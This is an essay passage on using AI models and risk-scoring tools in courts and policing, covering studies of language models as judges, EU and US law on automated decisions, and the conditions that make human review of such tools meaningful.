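Even then, judges may not depart from the rule as readily as Posner suggests. Cynthia Norton, the chief bankruptcy judge in western Missouri, says that if the law requires her to create a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it." But she may rule from the bench instead of publishing an opinion, or add a footnote urging the higher court to reconsider. She also warns lawyers that a ruling may hurt them and suggests that they settle.

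Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a much larger comparison, with about 50,000 decisions on short written cases across six experiments. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People weighed the legal rule against the justice of the result. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, so formalism is probably not a fixed property of the technology.

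Whoever writes the instructions for such a model therefore decides how much weight it gives to justice in every case. This is much like setting the threshold for a risk score, but a threshold is a published number, while the effect of an instruction is hard to know without testing.

The models also varied much less than people did. Katz and Zamir see this as mostly a virtue, but it has drawbacks. If 50 judges read an unclear clause in a standard lease differently, some tenants win, some lose, and an appeal court will probably have to settle the question. If one model decides all the cases and misreads the clause against the tenants, they all lose, and the agreement between the rulings makes the mistake harder to notice.

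### Changing the question or the model

A model that is consistent across defendants may still give different answers to different versions of the same question. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked models to interpret legal language and found that the format of the question could change the answer. The models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's judgements, and the correlation varied widely between models and versions of the question.

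Judges have begun to consult language models about the meaning of words. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked one whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the answer did not decide the case. Supporters see such answers as evidence of how ordinary people use language. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen reject the claim that consulting models makes judging more objective. A judge still has to choose a model and decide how to word the question, and Purushothama and colleagues show that both choices can affect the answer.

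The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, describes a criminal appeal about a dog left in a car for an hour and twenty minutes when it was 98°F (37°C) outside. One judge, who would have upheld the conviction, asked ChatGPT whether this was likely to harm the dog and found that the answer matched common sense. The majority responded by giving ChatGPT the facts of an earlier case. Norton warns that a judge who consults ChatGPT may rely on information that the parties never had a chance to rebut. If the wording of the question affects the answer, each side also needs a chance to suggest a different question.

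Models do better on some questions of ordinary judgement. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025) reports that some of them track how ordinary people decide whether behaviour was reasonable, a test that courts use in cases ranging from road accidents to contracts. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) describes a newer comparison in which chatbots did well in some areas but showed worrying trends in others. Neither result settles what a court should do, because legal scholars disagree about whether "reasonable" describes what people think or an ideal they ought to meet. A model that predicted public opinion perfectly would also reproduce the public's prejudices.

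Different models can also give opposite advice. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract* describes a study that asked five systems whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable deal comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. In the baseline test, GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time, a wider gap than the one between Miami's asylum judges.

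Advice to a client isn't a ruling, so the differences might be smaller in court. Giving every judge the same model would remove the differences between courtrooms, but it would make the court system's choice of which model to buy very consequential. An update from the supplier could change the outcomes of thousands of cases without any change in the law.

Writing a whole judgment is also harder than choosing between two states' laws. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears public procurement disputes. They scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice test, although the examiners expected more than 90%. GPT-4.1 extracted formal details such as dates and parties with over 97% accuracy, but all three models analysed the substance of the cases badly. Some of their judgments still looked professional to non-experts.

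All these named models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. But a defendant without a lawyer might easily mistake a well-written judgment for a sound one. Before relying on any model, a court would need to vary details that shouldn't matter and see whether the rulings changed. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) does this with many details, including the presiding judge's religion and savings.

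### Wanting a human judge even if the machine is accurate

Even if later models passed all these tests and reached the right result at least as often as judges do, many lawyers would still object. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that any human or computer can put words on a page, but that something more is needed to make those words a legitimate act of interpretation. Paar's *Justice Not Found* (2026) similarly accepts that a model can sound exactly like a judge but denies that this makes it one.

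The "something more" might be a hearing before someone who can understand, a person who answers for the decision, or a court that can develop the law. Each is a good reason to object to a machine whose rulings are final, but these objections are harder to make against a system in which a model rules first and anyone who loses can have a human judge rehear the case from the start.

#### Being heard

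A mother who may lose custody of her child has reason to want a judge who knows what such a loss means. She wants to put her case to another person, who could be in her position and has to look at her while deciding. Her claim to a human judge doesn't depend on whether language models understand anything, which philosophers dispute. Research on procedural justice, much of it by the psychologist Tom Tyler, suggests that people accept an unfavourable decision more readily when they feel someone has listened to them.

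Hearings can also change results. Norton says she has often expected to rule one way and then ruled the other after hearing the evidence and arguments. A model can change its answer in response to new arguments as well, so this is a reason to hold a hearing, but not necessarily before a human judge. Some people, like those Turkle described, would rather not have a human listener.

A right to appeal gives the mother her hearing only if she uses it. Suppose a model decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 wrong. If 40% of the people it wronged appeal, and judges correct nine in ten of those cases, 180 mistakes are fixed and 320 remain. The people who don't appeal are likely to include those who can't afford a lawyer or can't follow the ruling. They may also assume that the computer is right. Most people might accept that risk to get a quick decision on a parking fine, but it is much harder to justify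 in a custody case.

An appeal may also come too late. If a model sent Tom to jail until trial, he could lose his job before a judge looked at the file. A tenant who wins an appeal after an eviction may find someone else living in the flat. In cases like these, an appeal protects people only if the ruling takes effect after the appeal is decided, and in a detention case the court must still either hold or release the defendant in the meantime.

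#### Answering for the decision

Posner's first objection to AI judges is that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. The worry is fair, but the war crimes experiment suggests it applies to people too. The judges' decisions varied with the defendant, and their written reasons never mentioned this influence. If a ruling is legitimate only when it accurately states what led to the decision, many human rulings would not be legitimate.

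Judges do accept responsibility in a way that a model can't. Colleagues can criticise a judge, a disciplinary body can investigate her for misconduct, and in some American states voters can remove her. None of this would mean anything to a model. Its supplier or the court that bought it could answer for how well it works in general, but neither would have considered Tom's case. Posner would insist on a person even when a case is so close that either result would be defensible: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

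If a language model decides cases and a human judge hears only the appeals, no judge takes responsibility for the rulings that nobody appeals. A court could ask a judge to approve every ruling, but if she approved 200 a day, her responsibility would be largely nominal. It could instead accept that some rulings need no judge to take responsibility for them unless a party objects. Estonia's payment orders for small debts already come close to this, and few people seem to regard them as unjust. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a prison sentence, because the state itself inflicts the harm and owes the prisoner an explanation from someone with the authority to refuse to impose it.

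#### Developing the law

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, courts make law as they decide cases. A ruling on a dispute that no earlier judge foresaw becomes a precedent for the next one. Posner argues that models learn only the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, and not what moved the judges or how courts respond to each other and to political pressure. A model that has learned the official story might apply old categories to new problems indefinitely. If courts published its rulings and suppliers trained later models on them, the law would drift towards whatever models tend to write.

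The right to appeal answers much of this objection, because appeal courts already make most binding precedents and trial judges mostly follow them. Legislatures can also change the law. But it is still difficult to get the hard cases to the appeal court. Norton uses footnotes to tell a higher court that a rule is working badly, even when she has to apply it. A model could be told to flag such cases, but it would need to identify injustice while applying a rule that doesn't account for it. The models that Katz and Zamir tested were poor at doing both at once.

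The arguments support different arrangements. The need to develop the law requires human judges at the top of the court system, but not in every courtroom. The other two arguments require a person much earlier in the process when the decision is serious or hard to reverse, which includes most decisions to lock someone up.

### What officials accept and what courts use

Senior judges and international bodies disagree about how much AI to allow in judging. Lat recalls in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)* that John Roberts, the US Chief Justice, wrote in 2023 that he was sure judges were not about to become obsolete. His prediction leaves open whether a court should use a machine that could do a judge's job.

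Sir Geoffrey Vos addressed that question as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. He placed decisions on a spectrum. Machines might properly settle some routine disputes about money, while a person should still decide whether to take a child from its parents. Jonathan Sumption, a former justice of the UK Supreme Court, opposes using machines as judges. Vos's position fits the arguments above better than a uniform rule would, but somebody has to decide where each type of case belongs on the spectrum, and a government short of money for courts will be tempted to classify more cases as routine.

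Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, treats access to a human judge as part of the right to a fair hearing. UNESCO's guidelines for courts, published in December 2025, would let AI assist judges but not replace them. In India, the High Court of Kerala went further with a 2025 policy that forbids its district courts to use AI tools to reach any finding or judgment. Such a ban is clear but hard to enforce, because a judge can consult a chatbot on her own phone.

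The tools courts have built mostly help to write rulings. A local court in Frankfurt developed a program called Frauke for its many claims about delayed and cancelled flights. It picks out details such as the length of the delay and suggests passages from earlier judgments, while the judge decides who wins. Flight claims suit this kind of tool because European rules set fixed amounts of compensation and the same few issues recur.

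Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which runs the island's courts, developed a tool to draft judgments in cases of drink-driving and helping fraudsters. A judge is again supposed to check the draft and make the decision. But these are criminal cases, and a complete draft gives the judge more to agree with than a list of flight details does. If she reads it before forming her own view, it could anchor her decision, much as the prosecutor's demand did for the German lawyers who rolled dice.

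Private arbitration, in which the parties agree to let someone other than a judge decide their dispute, may go further than the courts in using AI. Posner thinks AI could catch on there first because it would decide disputes faster and much more cheaply. The American Arbitration Association has introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely on paper. A human arbitrator reviews its draft decision before it becomes an award.

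Two building firms that choose this procedure knowingly give up their claim to a human hearing, and they can protect their own interests. Consent means much less when the arbitration clause is in the small print of a phone contract. American courts can overturn an arbitrator's award only on narrow grounds, so if a company removed the human reviewer, a customer who lost might never have a person consider whether the decision was right.

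## What human control of an automated decision requires

Lawmakers have written many rules that require a person to review a machine's output. Most of these rules specify who makes the decision, but not what that person has to know, how much time she gets or what happens when she is wrong.

### The rules in Europe

The EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive governs how police, prosecutors and criminal courts handle personal data. Article 11 bans decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they harm a person's legal position or significantly affect them (*CHAPTER II Principles*, 2020). A country can authorise such decisions by law, but the law must at least give the person a right to human intervention. Article 11 also bans profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, if it leads to discrimination on grounds such as race or religion.

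Much depends on the word "solely". If a judge always follows the score, it is unclear whether she has decided anything. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, however, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

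The SCHUFA ruling concerns the EU's general data protection law, which doesn't cover criminal cases. But Article 11 uses nearly the same words, so a court could well read it the same way. A risk score might then count as the decision even though a judge had signed the order. Nobody yet knows how heavily the judge would have to rely on the score for that to happen. How often judges agree with the score is a poor measure of reliance, because in Dane County most decisions matched the recommendation even when the judge hadn't seen it. To apply the SCHUFA test fairly, a court would need to know what officials would have done without the score, and few agencies collect that information.

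Article 5 of the EU's AI Act also forbids using an AI system to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban exempts tools that support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts directly related to criminal activity, according to Orrick's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data protection, describes the Commission's conditions for applying the ban as a high threshold. A crime map falls outside the ban because it makes predictions about places, not people. A score like Tom's, which depends partly on convictions and a pending charge, would probably fall outside it too. The ban began to apply in February 2025. About a year later, no authority had announced any enforcement action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's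 *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

Tools that are not banned may still count as "high-risk", which brings duties. In the version of the Act published by the Council of the European Union, a system used for one of the listed purposes always counts as posing significant risks if it profiles people. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. These duties make oversight possible, but a supplier could meet them all and still sell the system to a court where nobody ever overrides its output.

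When a system identifies someone from their face or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. According to the Act's explanation of this rule, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one of the two may be the system's operator, and entries in the system's log may be enough to show that both checked. Countries can exempt the police if they consider the rule disproportionate. This exemption covers some of the cases where the check matters most, because a wrong match can lead the police to detain an innocent person.

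*Recital 61* of the Act states that final decision-making in courts "must remain a human-driven activity", but recitals explain a law and don't create duties by themselves. The duties come from the high-risk rules, which the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* illustrates with examples. A program that drafts judgments or payment orders is high-risk. A program that checks a judge's finished draft for factual questions she has overlooked, without suggesting the answers, is exempt. So it already matters to the Commission whether the judge or the program goes first.

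Most of these duties don't apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the original start date for listed uses, including those in law enforcement, was 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved it to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then must comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force could therefore keep using an unmodified face matching program for almost four more years before the oversight rules apply to it.

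### Two American rulings

In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also linked him to a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't properly challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret.

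In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence imposed by a judge who had considered the defendant's COMPAS score, an estimate of his risk of reoffending. It required reports with a COMPAS score to carry written warnings, for example that the company keeps its method secret and that the score relies on data about groups. It also held that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. But a judge influenced by the score can nearly always find such reasons, because sentencing law offers plenty of them. She also can't learn from the warnings how much to discount the score.

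In *State v. Walls* (2017), by contrast, the Kansas Court of Appeals held that a trial court had denied John Walls due process by withholding his completed LSI-R assessment. The trial court had ordered the assessment and used it in setting the conditions of his probation, which put him under close supervision, but it let him see only a summary of the scores. The appeal court reasoned that this left him unable to challenge the accuracy of information that the trial court had to rely on.

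The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Loomis could check the answers in his COMPAS report, and the Wisconsin court counted that in favour of the procedure. Walls won access to similar information, and neither man won access to a secret formula. But Walls's right to that information is probably more useful to a defendant than the warnings in *Loomis*. A defendant can spot another man's conviction in his file without knowing how many points a conviction carries, but to judge whether that number is right he would need thousands of cases and someone trained to analyse them.

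### Does a rule requiring oversight do any good?

Ben Green, whose experiments with Yiling Chen came up earlier, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and objected that they rely on people to do what studies show people do badly, such as noticing which recommendations are wrong. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt weak or unfair tools, because they create false confidence that officials will catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official who failed to catch it.

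Green would require an agency to justify its choice of a tool and produce evidence that the planned oversight works before using it. The public could review both the justification and the evidence. The evidence in earlier sections mostly supports his first objection, since few judges improved on an algorithm by overriding it. *Loomis* is a fair example of his second objection, since the court listed serious doubts about COMPAS but allowed its use, partly because judges could disagree with its scores.

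The best reply is that these studies tested a weak form of oversight. In Dane County, the judge received a printout and was free to ignore it. Nobody required her to write down her own view first, or told her afterwards how her overrides had turned out. The results are strong evidence against relying on a bare power to override, but they provide little evidence about how a better procedure would work. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* similarly argues that overseers should be part of how an organisation makes and governs its decisions, rather than a separate check. A person in the procedure can also do more than forecast, such as hear that Tom's mother was in hospital and answer to him for the result.

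But anyone who makes this reply has to spell out the better procedure and show that it works. Ten conditions seem necessary, each based on a way human review has failed or could easily fail.

### What the person deciding needs

An official needs the authority to refuse the system's output, because otherwise she only passes it on. Judges usually have this authority formally, but informal pressure can still take it away, as it would have under the British chief inspector's plan to give officers points for each hot spot they visited. Field studies have tested authority more than any other condition, nearly always without the other conditions in place, and the results are disappointing. Judges in Dane County and Kentucky were free to depart from the tool and often did, but the results fell far short of the gains that simulations had predicted.

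A judge also needs enough time to question the system's output. One who approves 200 rulings in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is barely enough to read the output and not enough to look for a reason to doubt it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) reviewed experiments on automation, many of them about flying, and found that people, including experts, neglect to monitor a machine when other tasks compete for their attention. The need for time is therefore well supported by laboratory evidence, but it still has to be tested in a courtroom.

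More time doesn't help if everything she reads comes from the same source. She needs evidence that someone gathered independently of the output. In the face matching example, only about one in 21 of the names that the program returned belonged to the thief. Suppose a witness would pick out the real thief 60% of the time and a stranger who looks like him 50% of the time. If the witness picks Leo, the chance that he is the thief rises from 5% to only 6%. Suppose instead that phone records place him near the shop, which would be true of 90% of thieves but only 5% of lookalikes. The chance then rises from 5% to 47%, and a second piece of independent evidence of the same strength would bring it to 94%. The percentages are invented, but the reasoning is ordinary probability. A study would still need to test whether detectives who must find such evidence look for it with an open mind.

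To avoid anchoring on the output, the official could form a view before she sees it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs of this general kind in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using a task in which people chose ingredients for meals. Making people think before they could rely on the program's advice reduced overreliance more than simply explaining the advice did, though people disliked the designs that worked best. However, Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton (2021) found that laypeople asked to predict rearrests did not anchor on the instrument's prediction.

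Having people decide before they see the system's output also has a drawback. Once they have committed themselves, they may not change their minds, as the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggests. If a formula predicts missed hearings better than the judge does, a procedure that makes her less willing to revise her first guess will lose some of the formula's benefit. Deciding first makes more sense for face matches, where the picture itself creates the false impression.

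Training is the remedy agencies turn to most readily. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports governance specialists' view that oversight depends on "AI literacy, training and authority". The training has to cover the system's error rates in the official's own work. A detective should know, for instance, that most of the names the program returns are wrong.

It is less clear whether training works. Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that training about automation bias made people in a flight simulation less likely to follow wrong instructions from the machine, but no better at noticing problems it had missed. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training can't prevent automation bias. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues asked people to find a person in the software's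 lists of candidates. Students were wrong more than half the time, and passport officers who used the system daily did no better. Specialist examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups, so long training or careful selection may improve accuracy where daily practice doesn't. The 2026 amendments weakened the AI Act's general duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support this.

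Finally, the official should give written reasons for following the output as well as for departing from it. Kentucky's judges had to explain any departure from the lenient default. A rule like that makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. A legislature may want that when the default is release, but it is dangerous when the tool recommends jail. The reasons should include at least one fact, other than the output, that supports the decision.

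Another simulation by Skitka and colleagues, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), indirectly supports this condition. People who had to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of this kind. Still, as the war crimes experiment suggests, written reasons don't reliably show why the writer reached a decision, and they mainly give an appeal court something to check.

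### What the defendant needs

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that research on oversight usually concentrates on the professional who uses the system. It matters just as much whether the person being judged can understand and question what is happening. For a defendant, this means disclosure and the chance to appeal.

A person subject to such a decision needs to know that officials used a tool, what it produced and which recorded facts went into it, early enough to correct them. Otherwise, a mistake that only that person would recognise stays in the file. The Kansas ruling secures much of this when a court openly uses an assessment. It wouldn't have helped Robert McDaniel, who learned of Chicago's list from the police at his door, and it wouldn't help Leo if the warrant application left out the face match. The case for disclosure is legal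 and moral, and there is little evidence on how many errors it removes. A court could easily find out by counting the corrections that defendants request and the scores that change as a result.

Appeals can correct some of the errors that remain. In the earlier example of a model that got 500 claims wrong, appeals corrected only 180. If every losing party automatically got a review, judges with the same success rate would correct 450. For someone in jail, the review also has to be fast, and it should go to a different judge, who is less likely to defend the original decision. Article 11 guarantees human intervention but sets no deadline for it. The effect of such reviews on decisions made with risk scores is largely untested.

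### What the institution must do

Nobody can tell whether overrides help unless someone records them along with the outcomes. The judge in the earlier example had released 200 people against the tool's advice, but most judges won't have that many cases. If a judge has released only 20 people, each with a 40% risk of missing a hearing, chance alone could produce anything from four to 12 missed hearings, so five would not show whether the overrides helped. A small county would have to pool its records over several years or combine them with its neighbours' records. It could also withhold the score in a random share of cases, as Dane County did, which is the most reliable way to learn what effect the score has.

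The methods for measuring overrides are well tested. There is less evidence that measuring them improves decisions, and it comes from laboratory studies of feedback, such as the one by Lin and colleagues. But a judge who gets feedback about the people she wrongly released, and never about those she wrongly jailed, may start jailing more people.

Finally, somebody must have the power to withdraw the tool and a duty to consider doing so. The "stop" button in Article 14 halts a system that is visibly malfunctioning, but a tool can also do harm slowly while appearing to work. Chicago used versions of its list for six years, and kept the programme for three years after RAND found no detectable reduction in shootings among the people listed. An agency could avoid this by deciding in advance which results would end the programme, and by refusing any contract that makes leaving expensive. Satterthwaite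 (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, argues that governments should first ask whether another solution would be less risky. Nobody has compared agencies with and without a withdrawal rule, so the argument for one rests on experience and common sense.

### Two procedures that look supervised

Two invented procedures show how far a human in the loop can fall short. In both, a person approves every decision.

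In the first example, a court commissioner sees 50 defendants in five hours, or one every six minutes. The risk score and its recommendation are on the top sheet of each file. When the hearing starts, the defence lawyer receives the score but not the recorded facts behind it. The commissioner has had an hour's training on how to fill in the form, which asks for a reason only if she departs from the recommendation. A person she detains can ask for a review, which takes ten days. The county counts her overrides but doesn't track the outcomes. It has a five-year contract for the software.

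In the second case, a detective has a shop camera's picture of a thief. The operator of the face matching program decides that Leo is the closest match, and a colleague who has seen that conclusion confirms it. The shop assistant then picks Leo's photograph from a set of six. The detective applies for a warrant and mentions only the assistant's identification. The police force can cancel the software at any time but keeps no record of wrong matches.

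| Condition | Bail hearing | Face match |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to refuse | Met | Met |
| Time | Fails | Met, since a shop theft is rarely urgent |
| Independent evidence | Partly met, if the lawyer has found any | Fails, since the assistant reacts to the same face |
| View formed first | Fails | Fails, since the colleague sees the operator's answer |
| Training on error rates | Fails | Fails |
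| Reasons for following | Fails | Fails |
| Disclosure | Partly met | Fails |
| Appeal | Fails, because ten days is too long | Fails, because Leo hears nothing until his arrest |
| Measured overrides and outcomes | Partly met | Fails |
| Power to withdraw | Fails until the contract ends | Met, though the force has no data to act on |

### Repairing the bail hearing

Some changes to the bail hearing cost almost nothing. The clerk can put the score on a separate, sealed sheet that the commissioner opens after writing down a provisional decision. The software can print the facts behind the score for the defence lawyer on the morning of the hearing. The form can include a space for the commissioner's reasons in every case.

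Court time is limited, but the county doesn't have to divide it equally among defendants. Suppose the tool recommends release for 30 of the 50 defendants and the prosecutor doesn't object. Four minutes each may be enough for them, because a mistake won't put anyone in jail. If the other 20 get 15 minutes each, the first group takes two hours and the second takes five, so the session lasts seven hours instead of five.

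| Added work per session | Staff hours |
|---|---|
| Two more hours for the commissioner, clerk, prosecutor and defence lawyer | 8 |
| Fifteen minutes with a lawyer beforehand for each of 20 defendants | 5 |
| A 20-minute review the next day for each of ten people detained, with the same four roles | 13 |
| Half a day of an analyst's time to track overrides and outcomes | 4 |
| Total | 30 |

The repaired procedure takes 50 staff hours per session, up from 20. At $60 an hour, the extra 30 hours cost $1,800. If a day in jail costs the county $100 per person, the county recovers that money once the repairs save 18 days in jail, or less than two for each of the ten people detained. That is plausible, but the county shouldn't count on the saving until it has measured it, because the Dane County trial found that giving the judge a score didn't change the number of days people spent in jail. The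 calculation leaves out the jobs and homes that people lose while they wait in jail.

A county that can't afford all this could make the cheap changes and fund the next-day review before longer hearings. The review covers only the ten people who are in jail, and it gives their lawyers a night to find out, for example, that a client missed a hearing because his mother was ill.

### Repairing the face match

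Two people check the face match, as the AI Act generally requires, but the second check adds very little. Suppose each of them, working alone, would wrongly accept a lookalike such as Leo 20% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept him only 4% of the time. But if the colleague can see the operator's answer and agrees with it nine times in ten, this rises to 18%. In the flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow the machine when it was wrong.

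The colleague should therefore see only the pictures, not the program's ranking or the operator's conclusion, and should be free to say that none of the faces match. This check takes perhaps half an hour. It won't reduce the figure to 4%, because a man who looks very like the thief will tend to fool both the operator and the colleague.

The more important fix is to look for other evidence before anyone shows Leo's photograph to the assistant. A detective might need five hours to check where he was, look for the stolen goods and ask nearby shops for other footage. Writing up the reasons, disclosing the match in the warrant application and recording how the case turned out might take another half an hour. Rounding up to six hours per lead, a force that follows up 200 leads a year would need about 1,200 hours, or roughly 70% of one detective's working year.

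Leo can't appeal against a search he doesn't know about, so the judge who reads the warrant application is the only outsider who can protect him before his arrest. She can do that only if the police name the software in the application and state how often its matches are wrong, which is another reason for them to count the errors. For a shop theft, the police could also ask Leo where he was that day. An hour's conversation might clear him, but it could also warn him if he is the thief.

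If the camera had shown a kidnapping, the police couldn't spend five hours on background checks before they went to find the man. They could still treat the match as a reason to look for him and question him, and complete the remaining checks within hours instead of days. A stolen jacket doesn't justify postponing the checks, so a force that thinks it isn't worth six hours of a detective's time should drop the lead rather than skip them.
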